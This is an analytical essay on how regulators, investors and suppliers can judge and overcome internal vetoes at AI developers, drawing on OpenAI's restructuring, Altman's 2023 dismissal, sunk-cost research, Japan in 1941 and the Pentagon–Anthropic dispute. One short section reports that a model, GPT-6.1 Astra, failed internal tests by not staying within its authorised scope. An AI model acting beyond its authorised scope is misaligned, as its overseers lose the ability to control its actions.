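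The test can fail even against a clumsy bluffer, who may accept because he has decided six weeks is tolerable after all. A negotiator with a real veto behind him may refuse because he doesn't want a regulator talking to his investors, or because the investor is holding out for more money. The investor may also answer strategically when asked in advance, the problem Iida (1996) found with polls before talks. If such behaviour lowered acceptance in the real-veto group to 40%, an acceptance would still raise the probability of a real veto to 67%, but a refusal would lower it only to 43%. The outside party would then be wrong to treat a refusal as proof of a bluff.

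A clever bluffer can defeat the test by accepting, letting the outside party spend a month satisfying the investor, and then reporting that the board has concerns. If bluffers accept as often as honest negotiators, acceptance is no evidence and the probability that the veto is real stays at 50%. The bluffer can also recruit the investor, who can falsely claim to have objected to the testing, collect the compensation and then withdraw the objection.

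The outside party can make bluffing harder by asking at the start for a written list of everyone whose consent the deal needs. It can also ask the negotiator to sign the six-week commitment in advance, to take effect once the investor agrees. A bluffer who signs has given up what he was trying to protect. The outside party may have paid an investor who would have agreed for nothing, but it has its commitment, so whether the veto was real no longer matters much. The signature doesn't bind a head of research who can withhold the chips. Signing in advance also doesn't help if the alleged blocker takes instructions from the negotiator, as a compliant board might, because the negotiator can then arrange the refusal.

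### The constraint that OpenAI claimed in 2024 and 2025

An outside party with enough power can take the riskier step of holding its position to see whether the loss the developer predicted happens. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did something close to this with OpenAI, although they were enforcing charity law rather than running a test.

In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to take control of OpenAI away from its nonprofit board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The next month, *The New York Times* reported that money from a new funding round would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. OpenAI then argued publicly that it "must" restructure to raise the capital it needed.

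OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (May 2025) is a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general, answering nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that had asked him to intervene. Employees and investors could not hold ordinary shares in OpenAI, whose structure instead capped their returns. The lawyers said that many potential investors had declined to invest for this reason, and that the investments OpenAI did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". The letter doesn't set out the clauses containing these conditions or name the investors.

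OpenAI had already dropped the most contentious part of the plan ten days before the letter, when its board announced, after talks with both attorneys general, that the nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit could remove those directors at any time.

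The restructuring went through in October 2025 on roughly those lines, removing the caps on profit and adding safety terms that the attorneys general had obtained. Transformer put the nonprofit's stake at 26%, Microsoft's at 27%, and that of employees and other investors together at about 47%. Investors did not abandon the company over nonprofit control. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that it was valued at $852 billion by May 2026.

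This is good evidence that OpenAI could raise the money without removing the nonprofit from control. If the original claim was that investors required its removal, that claim was wrong, or at least the investors were willing to give way. It is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI had to restructure at all, because investors did get ordinary shares without caps, and nobody found out what they would have done if the caps had stayed.

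The investors may also have given up less than it seems. Transformer noted that the two boards were almost identical and that the nonprofit's directors largely deferred to Altman. An investor might accept a nonprofit with that board but refuse one that regularly blocked releases. The investors also had good reason to relax their conditions if they expected the company to grow, because they wouldn't have shared in that growth once their investment became debt.

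Whatever the investors would have done, OpenAI had accepted their conditions itself. Once it had signed, it could truthfully tell a regulator that its funding depended on restructuring. This resembles the buyer's bet, and as with the union officials, outsiders can't tell whether it was planned. A regulator in this position should ask whether the clause exists, when the developer agreed to it, and whether the investors would waive it.

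Microsoft's power to block the restructuring is easier to establish, because OpenAI appears to have made concessions to win its consent. The earlier agreement would have ended Microsoft's access to new technology once OpenAI declared it had achieved artificial general intelligence. Under the new one, Fortune reported, Microsoft keeps access to the models through 2032, including any that achieve it, and an independent panel has to verify the declaration. OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft in turn gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud. Some of this was probably ordinary commerce, but after nearly a year of talks, the terms look a lot like concessions to a company with a real veto.

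### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman as chief executive and also removed Brockman from the board. They had the formal power to do both. But five days later Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

The vote relied partly on a report that Sutskever, then a director, had prepared for his colleagues. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026) covers his testimony about it in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. In the report, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence. Helen Toner, another of the four, testified that the cause was a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single thing. Altman denied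 this on the stand. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), said he had not been trying to deceive the board.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, describes how the directors failed to convince executives and employees that Altman should go. Brockman resigned. The 95% of staff who signed the letter for Altman's return had no formal say over who ran the company, but hundreds of them said they would leave for Microsoft.

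They could say so because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that the board gave him no warning, although Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and that directors never explained their reasons clearly. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from joining Google or Musk, or starting their own company. He also wanted to protect Microsoft's $13 billion investment. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but its offer meant that the directors risked losing most of the company's staff if they kept Altman out.

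Another investor, Thrive Capital, gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. According to *The New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation, Thrive suspended a planned investment within hours of his dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead, with payouts to employees, only if he returned. Critics have called the staff letter a defence of those payouts. OpenAI's lawyers told the attorney general that there was "zero support" for that claim and that the employees' backing was sincere. Employees had reasons of both loyalty and money to support Altman that week, so we can't tell from the letter alone how much each mattered.

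Sutskever's behaviour gives reason not to count every signatory as a supporter of Altman. He voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter and voted to reinstate him. He testified that he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman for roughly a year before the dismissal vote.

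Altman's part in the reversal is less clear. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, contrasts Altman's claim that he was at first ready to accept the dismissal with *The New Yorker*'s account of the same days. In that account, Altman flew home and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", and he told the reporters that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. If this account is right, the staff's veto was partly a result of organising, which matters when predicting whether staff would act the same way in a dispute over a safety commitment.

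Nobody knows how many employees would have left, because the board gave way before they had to carry out the threat. A successful bluff would have looked the same from outside. Still, an outside party that had relied on the board in October 2023 would have been badly mistaken. If the directors had promised to replace a chief executive who withheld safety information from them, they would have had the formal power to do it, but they probably couldn't have kept the promise.

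### Evidence about who decides

Charters and bylaws are usually the easiest documents to obtain, and they are fairly reliable on formal rights because courts can hold a company to them. They reveal little about who holds power in practice. They can also make one veto look like two when the same people sit on both bodies. OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation are separate bodies, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the corporation's. An outside party should therefore compare the boards' members before counting each board as a separate veto.

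Board minutes can show that a vote took place, but nobody outside OpenAI can establish that there was one on the 20% promise. A customer can ask for a certified copy of the resolution approving a commitment, and a regulator with investigative powers can demand more. But companies write minutes knowing that lawyers may read them, and directors often settle their disagreements beforehand. Minutes are unlikely to preserve evidence like the Slack messages described in thezvi's account of the *New Yorker* article, which says Sutskever gathered about seventy pages of them for his fellow directors and sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman.

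When a developer says an investor or supplier is blocking a commitment, the contract is the best thing to ask for. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft obtained a right to take part in "major decisions" affecting its commercial use of OpenAI's technology. But the developer chooses which clauses to show and may say the rest are confidential. A consent clause also establishes only whom the developer has to ask. The investor may be willing to agree, so the outside party should also ask for the investor's written answer.

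Witnesses in court speak under oath and face cross-examination, but many have a stake in the result. Musk owns a competing developer, and OpenAI calls his lawsuit an attack by a rival. Nadella was defending a company that Musk had sued. ABC7 News reports that Sutskever valued his OpenAI holding at about $7 billion. That gave him a reason to protect the company, so his confirmation that he had accused its chief executive of lying deserves more weight. Courts also limit the subjects witnesses can discuss. The judge in Musk's case excluded most questions about the 2025 restructuring, so the trial reveals little about whether investors would have insisted on it.

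Testimony can also help an outside party judge the negotiator. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati, in a recording played at the trial, said Altman told one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person". Altman denies being dishonest. An outside party that finds such an allegation credible should be slower to accept a negotiator's word about what his colleagues would refuse, and should try to hear it from them.

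Former directors and staff often know about vetoes that appear in no document. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter while she was on the board. In SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she also says the directors weren't getting the information they needed to do their job. But people who leave after a fight tend to remember it from their own side, and what they know goes out of date. Those who left on good terms may say little, perhaps because they still own shares.

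Recent departures can be just as hard to interpret. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three former employees allege that OpenAI dismissed them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. An outside party can't settle that dispute from the statements alone, but it can ask the former employees for details it can check elsewhere, such as who had to approve a test, who refused, and when.

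A negotiator who says that the investors would never agree should be able to name a decision that the investors stopped or changed, and the other side can ask for one. A good example makes the claim more believable, but the lack of one doesn't refute it, because managers tend not to propose things that they expect a powerful investor to reject.

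## Sunk costs and the threat of cutting a developer off

An outside party may find that the person blocking a commitment is protecting a project the developer has largely paid for. A sunk cost is money, effort or reputation already spent that no later decision can recover. In standard economic theory, sunk costs should not affect a decision, since they are the same whatever one does next, but people often let them. An outside party that loses patience may turn to a cut-off, which means withdrawing, or threatening to withdraw, capital, computing power, contracts or market access. A cut-off gives the developer more to lose by refusing, but it can also strengthen the resistance it was meant to overcome, as the American oil embargo arguably did in Japan in 1941.

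### Do people throw good money after bad?

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive at a struggling company. Some students chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development, while others learned that someone else had chosen. The scenario then moved forward five years. The chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and every student had another $20 million to split between the two divisions.

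In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report that students who had made the first choice put 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) into their division if it had done badly, but only 46.0% ($9.2 million) if it had done well. Armstrong and his coauthors point out that this wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the students knew too little about future returns to work out the better investment.

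Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the effect of past spending itself. They sold season tickets for a university theatre at randomly assigned prices of $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discounted groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the discount had no significant effect over the whole season, so the experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests.

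Their questionnaires produced a much larger effect. Participants imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival brought out a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 participants, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the research funds. When the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested developing the plane for $1 million, only 10 of 60 agreed. The result was the same when the new plane would cost $10 million.

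This comparison is flawed because participants in the first group could get a ten-million-dollar plane by spending one more million, while the others had to pay full price for either a one-million-dollar plane or a ten-million-dollar one. Some of the gap may reflect how cheap it was to finish, which is a good reason to continue. But that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the rival had a better plane.

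Arkes and Blumer also found that students who had learned about sunk costs in an economics course did no better on a similar question than students who had not. An outside party probably won't get far by explaining the concept to a head of research.

Staw's result has not held up well. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 participants, using decisions about advertising and product design. In five of them, people whose first choice had done badly reinvested a smaller share than people whose choice had done well, the opposite of what Staw found. The other two differences were not statistically significant. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) gave Staw's original story in Polish translation to another 365 people. It made no difference whether participants had made the first choice themselves, and on average they favoured the division that was doing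 better.

Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, a step the Polish study left out. That step could be the one that matters most in a company, because heads of research and product have usually argued for their projects in front of colleagues.

FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the Polish failure and a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025, preregistered) found partial support for Staw. But a 2012 review of more than 160 studies by Sleesman and colleagues found strong evidence that people persist more when they have already spent money or time. Reviews like this overstate an effect if failed studies go unpublished. Past spending probably does make people persist, but Staw's narrower claim, that they persist most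 with failures they chose themselves, is in more doubt.

A common remedy is to let someone who didn't start the project decide whether to continue it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation rather than on students and found support for it under some conditions. But a new manager may still feel bound by what a predecessor spent. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 participants on sunk costs, including costs that other people had paid. In one scenario, people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time and money into it.

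### When defending a project is reasonable

A company can have good reasons to finish a project that it would never start today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs 100 to develop and will earn 30, so nobody would begin the project. If the developer has already spent 90, it can earn 30 by spending another 10. A safety commitment that adds 15 to the remaining cost still leaves a small profit. If the commitment adds 25, the developer should stop, whatever it has already spent. When a head of product says "we have already spent 90", he may simply mean that the model is nearly finished, and it would be useful for an outside party to ask how much it would cost to finish it safely.

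McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is rational in many situations to consider sunk costs, because past spending can provide information, affect reputation, or limit the money and time that remain. A developer that has spent a year on a model has learned which approaches fail, so it may be closer to success than when it started. If it often drops projects halfway, partners will hesitate to build products around the next one. If it has used most of its budget, it may not be able to afford an alternative that looks better. O'Brien and Folta (2009) argue that a company that leaves an industry gives up the option to profit if conditions improve, so it should leave only when its expected losses exceed the value of that option.

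These arguments justify persistence when it benefits the company, but a faction can also have sound reasons to persist when the company would do better to stop. If a developer cancels a model, the head of the project may lose his budget, his staff and his chance of promotion. These losses lie in the future, so he does not commit the sunk cost fallacy by trying to avoid them. As Armstrong and colleagues note, a manager whose career depends on avoiding bad decisions may sensibly support a project that his firm should abandon.

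Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, describe a manager who has just bought expensive equipment when something cheaper to run appears. He refuses to switch, saying he doesn't want to waste the investment. They explain his refusal by his concern for his reputation and his private information. If he switched, his superiors would learn that he had chosen badly the first time.

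People may appeal to past spending because the argument persuades others. Arkes and Blumer quote two United States senators who defended an expensive waterway in 1981 by saying that stopping would waste the money already spent. They accept that the senators may have had other motives, but think it telling that they chose this argument. They also quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to get plants under construction before opponents noticed, because he believed no one would stop them after that. A faction inside a developer could do the same by starting a large training run before the safety committee meets. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* suggests that the convincing cases of the sunk cost fallacy occur in organisations and probably have causes outside psychology, such as competition.

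An outside party can test why a faction cites sunk costs by changing what the faction would lose by agreeing. Suppose a regulator asks for a four-month delay and the head of the project refuses, citing the money spent. The developer could guarantee his team its budget and staff during the delay. If he then agrees, he was probably protecting his position. If he still refuses, he may honestly believe in the project, or he may doubt the guarantee. Showing him that the money can't be recovered would address none of these reasons.

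### What a cut-off does inside a company

A cut-off makes the no-deal outcome (the dᵢ in the acceptance rule) worse, so threatening one adds little if it would mainly hurt people who already favour agreement. Suppose a cloud company threatens to stop supplying chips for training unless a developer accepts longer outside testing. The head of research, who supports the testing, would lose most of his work. The head of product, who opposes it, sells a model that runs on another company's chips and would hardly be affected for a year.

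A threat can also increase what people stand to lose by agreeing. Those who favoured agreement have usually told their colleagues that cooperation would keep relations with the outside party good, and a cut-off makes them look naive. Anyone who gives way also appears to have surrendered. Suppose the head of product would lose 30 by accepting the testing, and the threat adds 10 to his loss from refusing. If giving way in public raises his loss from accepting by 15, to 45, the threat has made him harder to persuade.

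The developer may also decide to act before its supplies run out. Say that it can release a new model now, with less testing than the outside party wants, or wait n months for an agreement that restores supply. Let W be the value of releasing now, A the value of the agreement, q the chance of getting it, and k the value that the developer loses each month as its chips or cash run down. If no agreement comes, it releases late, for W − kn. Waiting is better if

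q × A + (1 − q) × (W − kn) > W,

which, if the agreement is worth more than releasing now, gives

q > kn / (A − W + kn).

With the invented values W = 40, A = 60 and k = 10, the chance of agreement has to be at least this high:

| Wait | Value lost by waiting | Chance of agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 33% |
| 3 months | 30 | 60% |
| 6 months | 60 | 75% |

Without the cut-off, k would be zero and any chance of agreement would justify waiting. The cut-off therefore gives the developer a new reason to hurry. If the outside party reduced supply instead of ending it, so that each month of waiting lost only 2, a three-month wait would need a 23% chance of agreement to be justified. Raising the agreement's value from 60 to 100, with an equally severe cut-off, would lower the chance needed for a three-month wait from 60% to 33%.

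The formula depends only on the difference between A and W, so the answers would be the same if releasing now were worth −40 and the agreement −20. A developer may therefore rush into something it expects to go badly, because it expects to do even worse later. If a veto player values the agreement no more than acting now, no chance of getting it, however high, will persuade him to wait.

### Japan in 1941

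The Japanese government faced a choice of this kind in the months before it attacked Pearl Harbor. By the summer of 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and the United States wanted it to withdraw its troops. The prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, hoped for an understanding with the United States, but he could not govern without the army's consent. Only a serving general could be army minister, so the army could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister and refusing to name another, as it had done in 1940.

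In late July Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina. President Franklin Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States, and the British and Dutch took similar steps. Japan could no longer pay for American oil, which had made up roughly four fifths of its supply, and deliveries stopped.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted to cut off Japan's oil completely. Irvine Anderson, in *The 1941 De Facto Embargo on Oil to Japan* (1975), argues that he meant to let some oil through, and that officials including Dean Acheson turned the freeze into an embargo by not releasing funds. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), sees the embargo as Roosevelt's deliberate choice. If Anderson is right, the United States had an internal problem too, because the officials carrying out the threat made it harsher than Roosevelt had decided.

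The army was the main obstacle to leaving China, but the navy depended most on the oil. The cut-off put the navy in a hurry, although its leaders were more reluctant than the army's and had serious doubts about a long war with the United States. At the end of July, Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that the oil stock would last about two years, or eighteen months in a war, and that if war was coming it would be better to strike early. In October he complained that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour and asked for a quick decision, according to the conference records that Nobutaka Ike translated in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967).

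On 6 September a conference before the emperor agreed that the government would decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of meeting Japan's demands by early October. The armed forces would finish their preparations by the end of October. Konoe had meanwhile proposed meeting Roosevelt in person, perhaps hoping to bring home an agreement that the army would find hard to reject. Washington wanted to settle the main principles first, and its reply on 2 October made clear that there would be no early meeting.

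Konoe gathered his ministers at his home on 12 October. The navy minister, Oikawa Koshiro, left the decision to the prime minister and would not say that the navy opposed war. Army officials had let the navy know that if it said plainly that it could not fight, this would help them restrain their own side, but the navy refused. For years it had justified its budget by preparing for a war with the United States, and admitting that it could not fight one would have prompted the army to ask how it had spent the money.

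Two days later the army minister, Tojo Hideki, told the cabinet that Japan could not withdraw from China. He spoke of hundreds of thousands of dead and wounded, the bereaved families and the tens of billions of yen already spent. This was a clear appeal to sunk costs, and as with the bland cake, the sacrifices were other people's. But Tojo also argued that withdrawal would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea, which was a claim about the future. The army's standing at home also depended on the war in China. We can't tell from his speech how much each of these reasons mattered to him.

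Konoe resigned on 16 October and Tojo succeeded him. The emperor asked the new government to reconsider the September decision, and it did so at length, but on 5 November another conference decided that Japan would go to war in early December if talks failed by the end of November. The government also approved two proposals. Under the broader one, most Japanese troops would leave China within two years of a peace there, while others would stay in parts of the country for about 25 years. Under the narrower one, Japan would withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to American actions that hindered its efforts to settle the war in China.

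The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, considered answering with a three-month truce and some oil for civilian use. He dropped the idea after Chinese objections and reports of Japanese troop movements. On 26 November he handed over what became known as the Hull note, which called for the withdrawal of all Japanese forces from China and Indochina. Hull did not specify whether China included Manchuria, and many in Tokyo assumed it did. The foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, who had pressed for diplomacy, stopped resisting war. The carriers bound for Hawaii had sailed before the note reached Tokyo, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded.

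Paul Schroeder, in *The Axis Alliance and Japanese-American Relations, 1941* (1958), argues that the United States had nearly achieved its more limited aims of weakening Japan's alliance with Germany and halting its advance southwards. In his view, the United States then turned a containable dispute into one that Japan would fight over by insisting on the liberation of China. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, also thought that Washington should have given Konoe his meeting. On this view, a limited agreement would have restored some oil and removed Japan's reason to act by December. It might also have lasted into the winter, when Germany's failure outside Moscow would have made war look less attractive.

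Herbert Feis, in *The Road to Pearl Harbor* (1950), doubts that Konoe could have delivered a settlement. The conferences he attended had already fixed his terms, and the army would not have accepted much less. An American offer of oil would also have helped Japan continue its war against China, and might have broken Chinese morale. A truce would not have bound Japanese commanders to stop preparing for war.

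The two sides partly answer different questions. Feis makes a strong case that no American concession short of abandoning China would have produced a lasting settlement, since the army could veto any settlement and gained little from better relations with Washington. Schroeder's case is stronger for a postponement, because a partial supply of oil would have slowed the decline that made the navy impatient, though nobody can establish how the army would have used the extra months.

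The worst an AI developer could do in a hurry is different in kind from what an empire could do. It might release a model early or move its work to a supplier that scrutinizes it less. Japan is still a useful comparison because the records show the factions' reasons in unusual detail, and because the cut-off hurt one military service most while the other held the decisive veto.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

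The United States government cut off an AI developer in February 2026 to remove safety limits. A regulator seeking a safety commitment would want the opposite, but the case still shows how people inside a developer respond to a threat.

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. It refused to let the department use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the evening of the 27th to agree. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that he would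 designate the company a supply-chain risk.

Hegseth said that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic. If the government could have enforced that ban, it would also have threatened Anthropic's supply of chips, because the company's cloud suppliers are military contractors. The formal letter in early March was narrower, and Anthropic said that it covered only the use of Claude in work for the department.

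Anthropic sued on 9 March, and two courts soon reached different results on temporary relief. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism protected by the First Amendment, and observed that the department could simply have stopped using Claude. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another procurement law while it considered the case. Neither court made a final ruling on whether the government had acted lawfully.

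The threat does not seem to have divided Anthropic. No senior person there appears to have argued publicly for accepting Hegseth's terms, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the same limits as Anthropic. Reuters reported in March that some of Anthropic's investors were pressing for a calmer approach, so some influential people may have wanted a compromise. Amodei also apologised for the tone of a leaked memo to staff in which he had attacked the administration and OpenAI. But people are less likely to dissent openly when their company is under public attack, and they may have disagreed more in private.

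Hegseth's threat reached Amodei, who had the authority to accept, but it failed because he had more to lose by agreeing than by refusing. The contract was small compared with the $14 billion of annualised revenue Anthropic had reported that month. The wider designation could have cost far more, and Anthropic told the court it might lose billions. But giving up the limits would have damaged Amodei's standing with staff who had joined partly because of such limits. The public deadline made backing down more humiliating, and after it passed the government offered no clear way to end the dispute short of full acceptance.

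OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department on the evening the deadline expired. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and said that the contract still contained protections against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that those protections were as strong as Anthropic's. If the protections were as strong, better wording might have settled the dispute with Anthropic; otherwise, the two companies valued the limits differently. Either way, the government had another supplier, which made it easier to cut Anthropic off but gave Anthropic's leaders no extra reason to agree.

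Anthropic did not face a shrinking stock either. It kept most of its customers and had time to wait for the courts. A developer that depended on one cloud company for all its chips would have had much less time.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays *The Wall Street Journal*'s account that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI must have spent a great deal on it, though the amount does not seem to be public. If past spending governed such decisions, a model weeks from release would be one of the hardest to stop.

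This is weak evidence against the idea that a developer will always defend what it has paid for. OpenAI may have lost less than it seems, since it can use the model internally or build a later one on what it learned. It had also just been through a series of security incidents, so a release that went wrong would have been unusually damaging. The people who built the model may also have had little career reason to defend it, if they kept their budgets and moved on to its successor. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a faction fought for the release and lost, or whether everyone agreed.

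Cases like this are also easier to see than the opposite ones. If a faction persuades its colleagues to release a model because of what it cost, outsiders see an ordinary launch. There seems to be no direct public evidence of sunk-cost reasoning inside an AI developer, such as minutes, testimony or messages in which somebody argues for a release so that the money isn't wasted. The experiments and the Japanese records make it plausible that such arguments occur. An outside party should check in each case whether they do, but should probably expect careers and launch dates to matter more.

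### When a cut-off helps

A cut-off is most likely to work when it affects the person blocking the commitment. If that is the head of product, a cloud company could keep supplying capacity for research but withhold the extra capacity the developer needs for the launch. It should first check whether the head of product could buy that capacity elsewhere.

The cut-off should also be reversible, which partly depends on what the outside party does. A supplier that gives the withheld chips to a rival can't return them when the developer agrees, and a minister who has called a company a danger to the country will find it awkward to sign a new contract with it. A partial measure or a threat that has not yet taken effect is easier to withdraw than a completed break. As the formula shows, a partial measure also gives the developer less reason to rush. Reversibility matters less to outside parties that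 want to slow a developer down whether or not it agrees to anything.

Finally, the developer needs a condition that it can meet and that will end the cut-off. "Complete these tests and give us the results" is better than "Become trustworthy", which is too vague. A demand that the chief executive abandon the company's central promises may be clear and still fail. The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets came with a list of problems to fix, and OpenAI's investors made their money conditional on a change of structure that the company could at least negotiate with regulators. The people who would do the work must also have the authority to do it.

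The condition has to fit the time available. If the tests take six months and the developer's chips will last for three, the developer can't comply even if everyone inside it agrees. The tests need computing power, so a supplier that wants them done has to leave the developer enough to run them.

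## Writing terms that can be accepted inside the company

Rewriting a request can win over people inside a developer whom a larger offer or a threat would leave unmoved. Suppose an investor wants an outside evaluator to test each of a developer's new models before release. In return it will pay a premium, $100 million more for its shares than anyone else would. (The investor, the developer and all the figures are invented.) Its first draft reads:

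> The company will arrange thorough independent testing of each new model and will not release it until the evaluator is satisfied. It will give the evaluator the staff and computing power required. The investor will pay the premium on signing.

The chief executive is willing to sign the commitment, but the head of product, who sets the launch dates, refuses to plan around it. He couldn't tell customers when a model would arrive, because nobody knows how long it takes to satisfy an evaluator. He would also lose engineers in the weeks before a launch, when he needs them most. The head of research objects too, because the chips would come from the research budget. If the chief executive signed anyway, the investor would have paid the whole premium, and neither manager would have a reason to cooperate.

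### Helping the other negotiator at home

*Level II Negotiations* (Sebenius, 2012) looks at how one side can help the other with its opponents at home, whereas most advice on internal opposition assumes that leaders will deal with their own side. The first step is to find out who those opponents are and what they want. In the 1990s Stuart Eizenstat negotiated for the United States over compensation for Nazi slave labour. He and his German counterpart, Otto Lambsdorff, had known each other for about 25 years, and each told the other what his own side was demanding. Lambsdorff suggested that President Clinton write to Chancellor Schröder, and Eizenstat credits the letter with bringing in a lot of money from German companies. The investor could similarly ask the chief executive what would help with the head of product.

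Changing the form of the terms may help. Sebenius's *Better Deals Through Level II Strategies*, a 2014 working paper, distinguishes tacit agreements from explicit ones, and agreements on a process from agreements on substance. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy publicly pledged not to invade Cuba and tacitly agreed to remove obsolete missiles from Turkey. The tacit part spared Kennedy trouble at home, but Khrushchev couldn't boast about it, and Cuba was among his colleagues' complaints when they removed him in 1964. A tacit safety commitment would also be very hard to check. The investor would do better to ask for a process with a start and an end than for a result that depends on someone's judgement, such as an evaluator's satisfaction.

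Kennedy didn't intend to invade Cuba anyway, but his pledge not to do so let Khrushchev tell the communist world that he had saved the Cuban revolution. Sebenius takes this example from the negotiation writer William Ury, who advises negotiators to help write the other side's "acceptance speech" by listing the people who will hear it, their likely criticisms and the best answers. The head of product's team will ask what he gave up and why. He could answer that he gave up four weeks, which he can plan for a year in advance, and that large customers will get the independent tests they have been asking for. The head of product will probably block the deal if the investor can't write a speech for him that he could plausibly give.

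Public claims of victory can undo this work. During the Geneva Accord, an unofficial attempt at an Israeli-Palestinian peace agreement, one Israeli participant wanted to show progress at home, and reports quoted him as saying that the Palestinians had given up the right of return, their claim that refugees may go back to homes in what is now Israel. Palestinians denied it almost at once, and the accord became less likely to win wider support. An investor that boasts that it forced a developer to accept testing could embarrass the chief executive in the same way. The two sides should agree on an announcement beforehand, and the head of product could even make it himself.

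The terms can also give benefits to objectors. Sebenius notes, however, that small factions are notorious for blocking trade deals even when offered compensation. They may doubt that they will be paid, or the money may not replace what they would lose. Preventing a loss, when the investor can, is usually safer than compensating for it.

The order in which the investor approaches people also matters. Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers* describes Sebenius's method of "backward mapping". A negotiator starts with the person who is hardest to persuade, asks whose prior agreement would make that person most likely to accept, and then asks the same question about each of those people. Allies don't always come first. When the United States built a coalition against Iraq in 1990, it left out Israel, its strongest ally in the region, because Israel's formal membership might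 have kept Arab states away. The developer's safety team is the investor's natural ally, but if the team backs the draft from the start, the head of product may see it as a victory for a rival faction. The investor might instead settle the question of chips with the head of research first.

Leaving the strongest objector until last has a drawback. *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* models a principal who bargains with two agents in turn, and finds that total welfare is highest when the principal starts with the agent who has more bargaining power. The first deal only partly accounts for the second agent's interests, and the resulting distortion grows as the principal's expected gain from the second deal shrinks. The result is only a rough guide here, because colleagues in one company differ from separate trading partners. The investor can reasonably ask for the head of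 product's objections early and leave his signature until late in the negotiation.

### German unification in 1990

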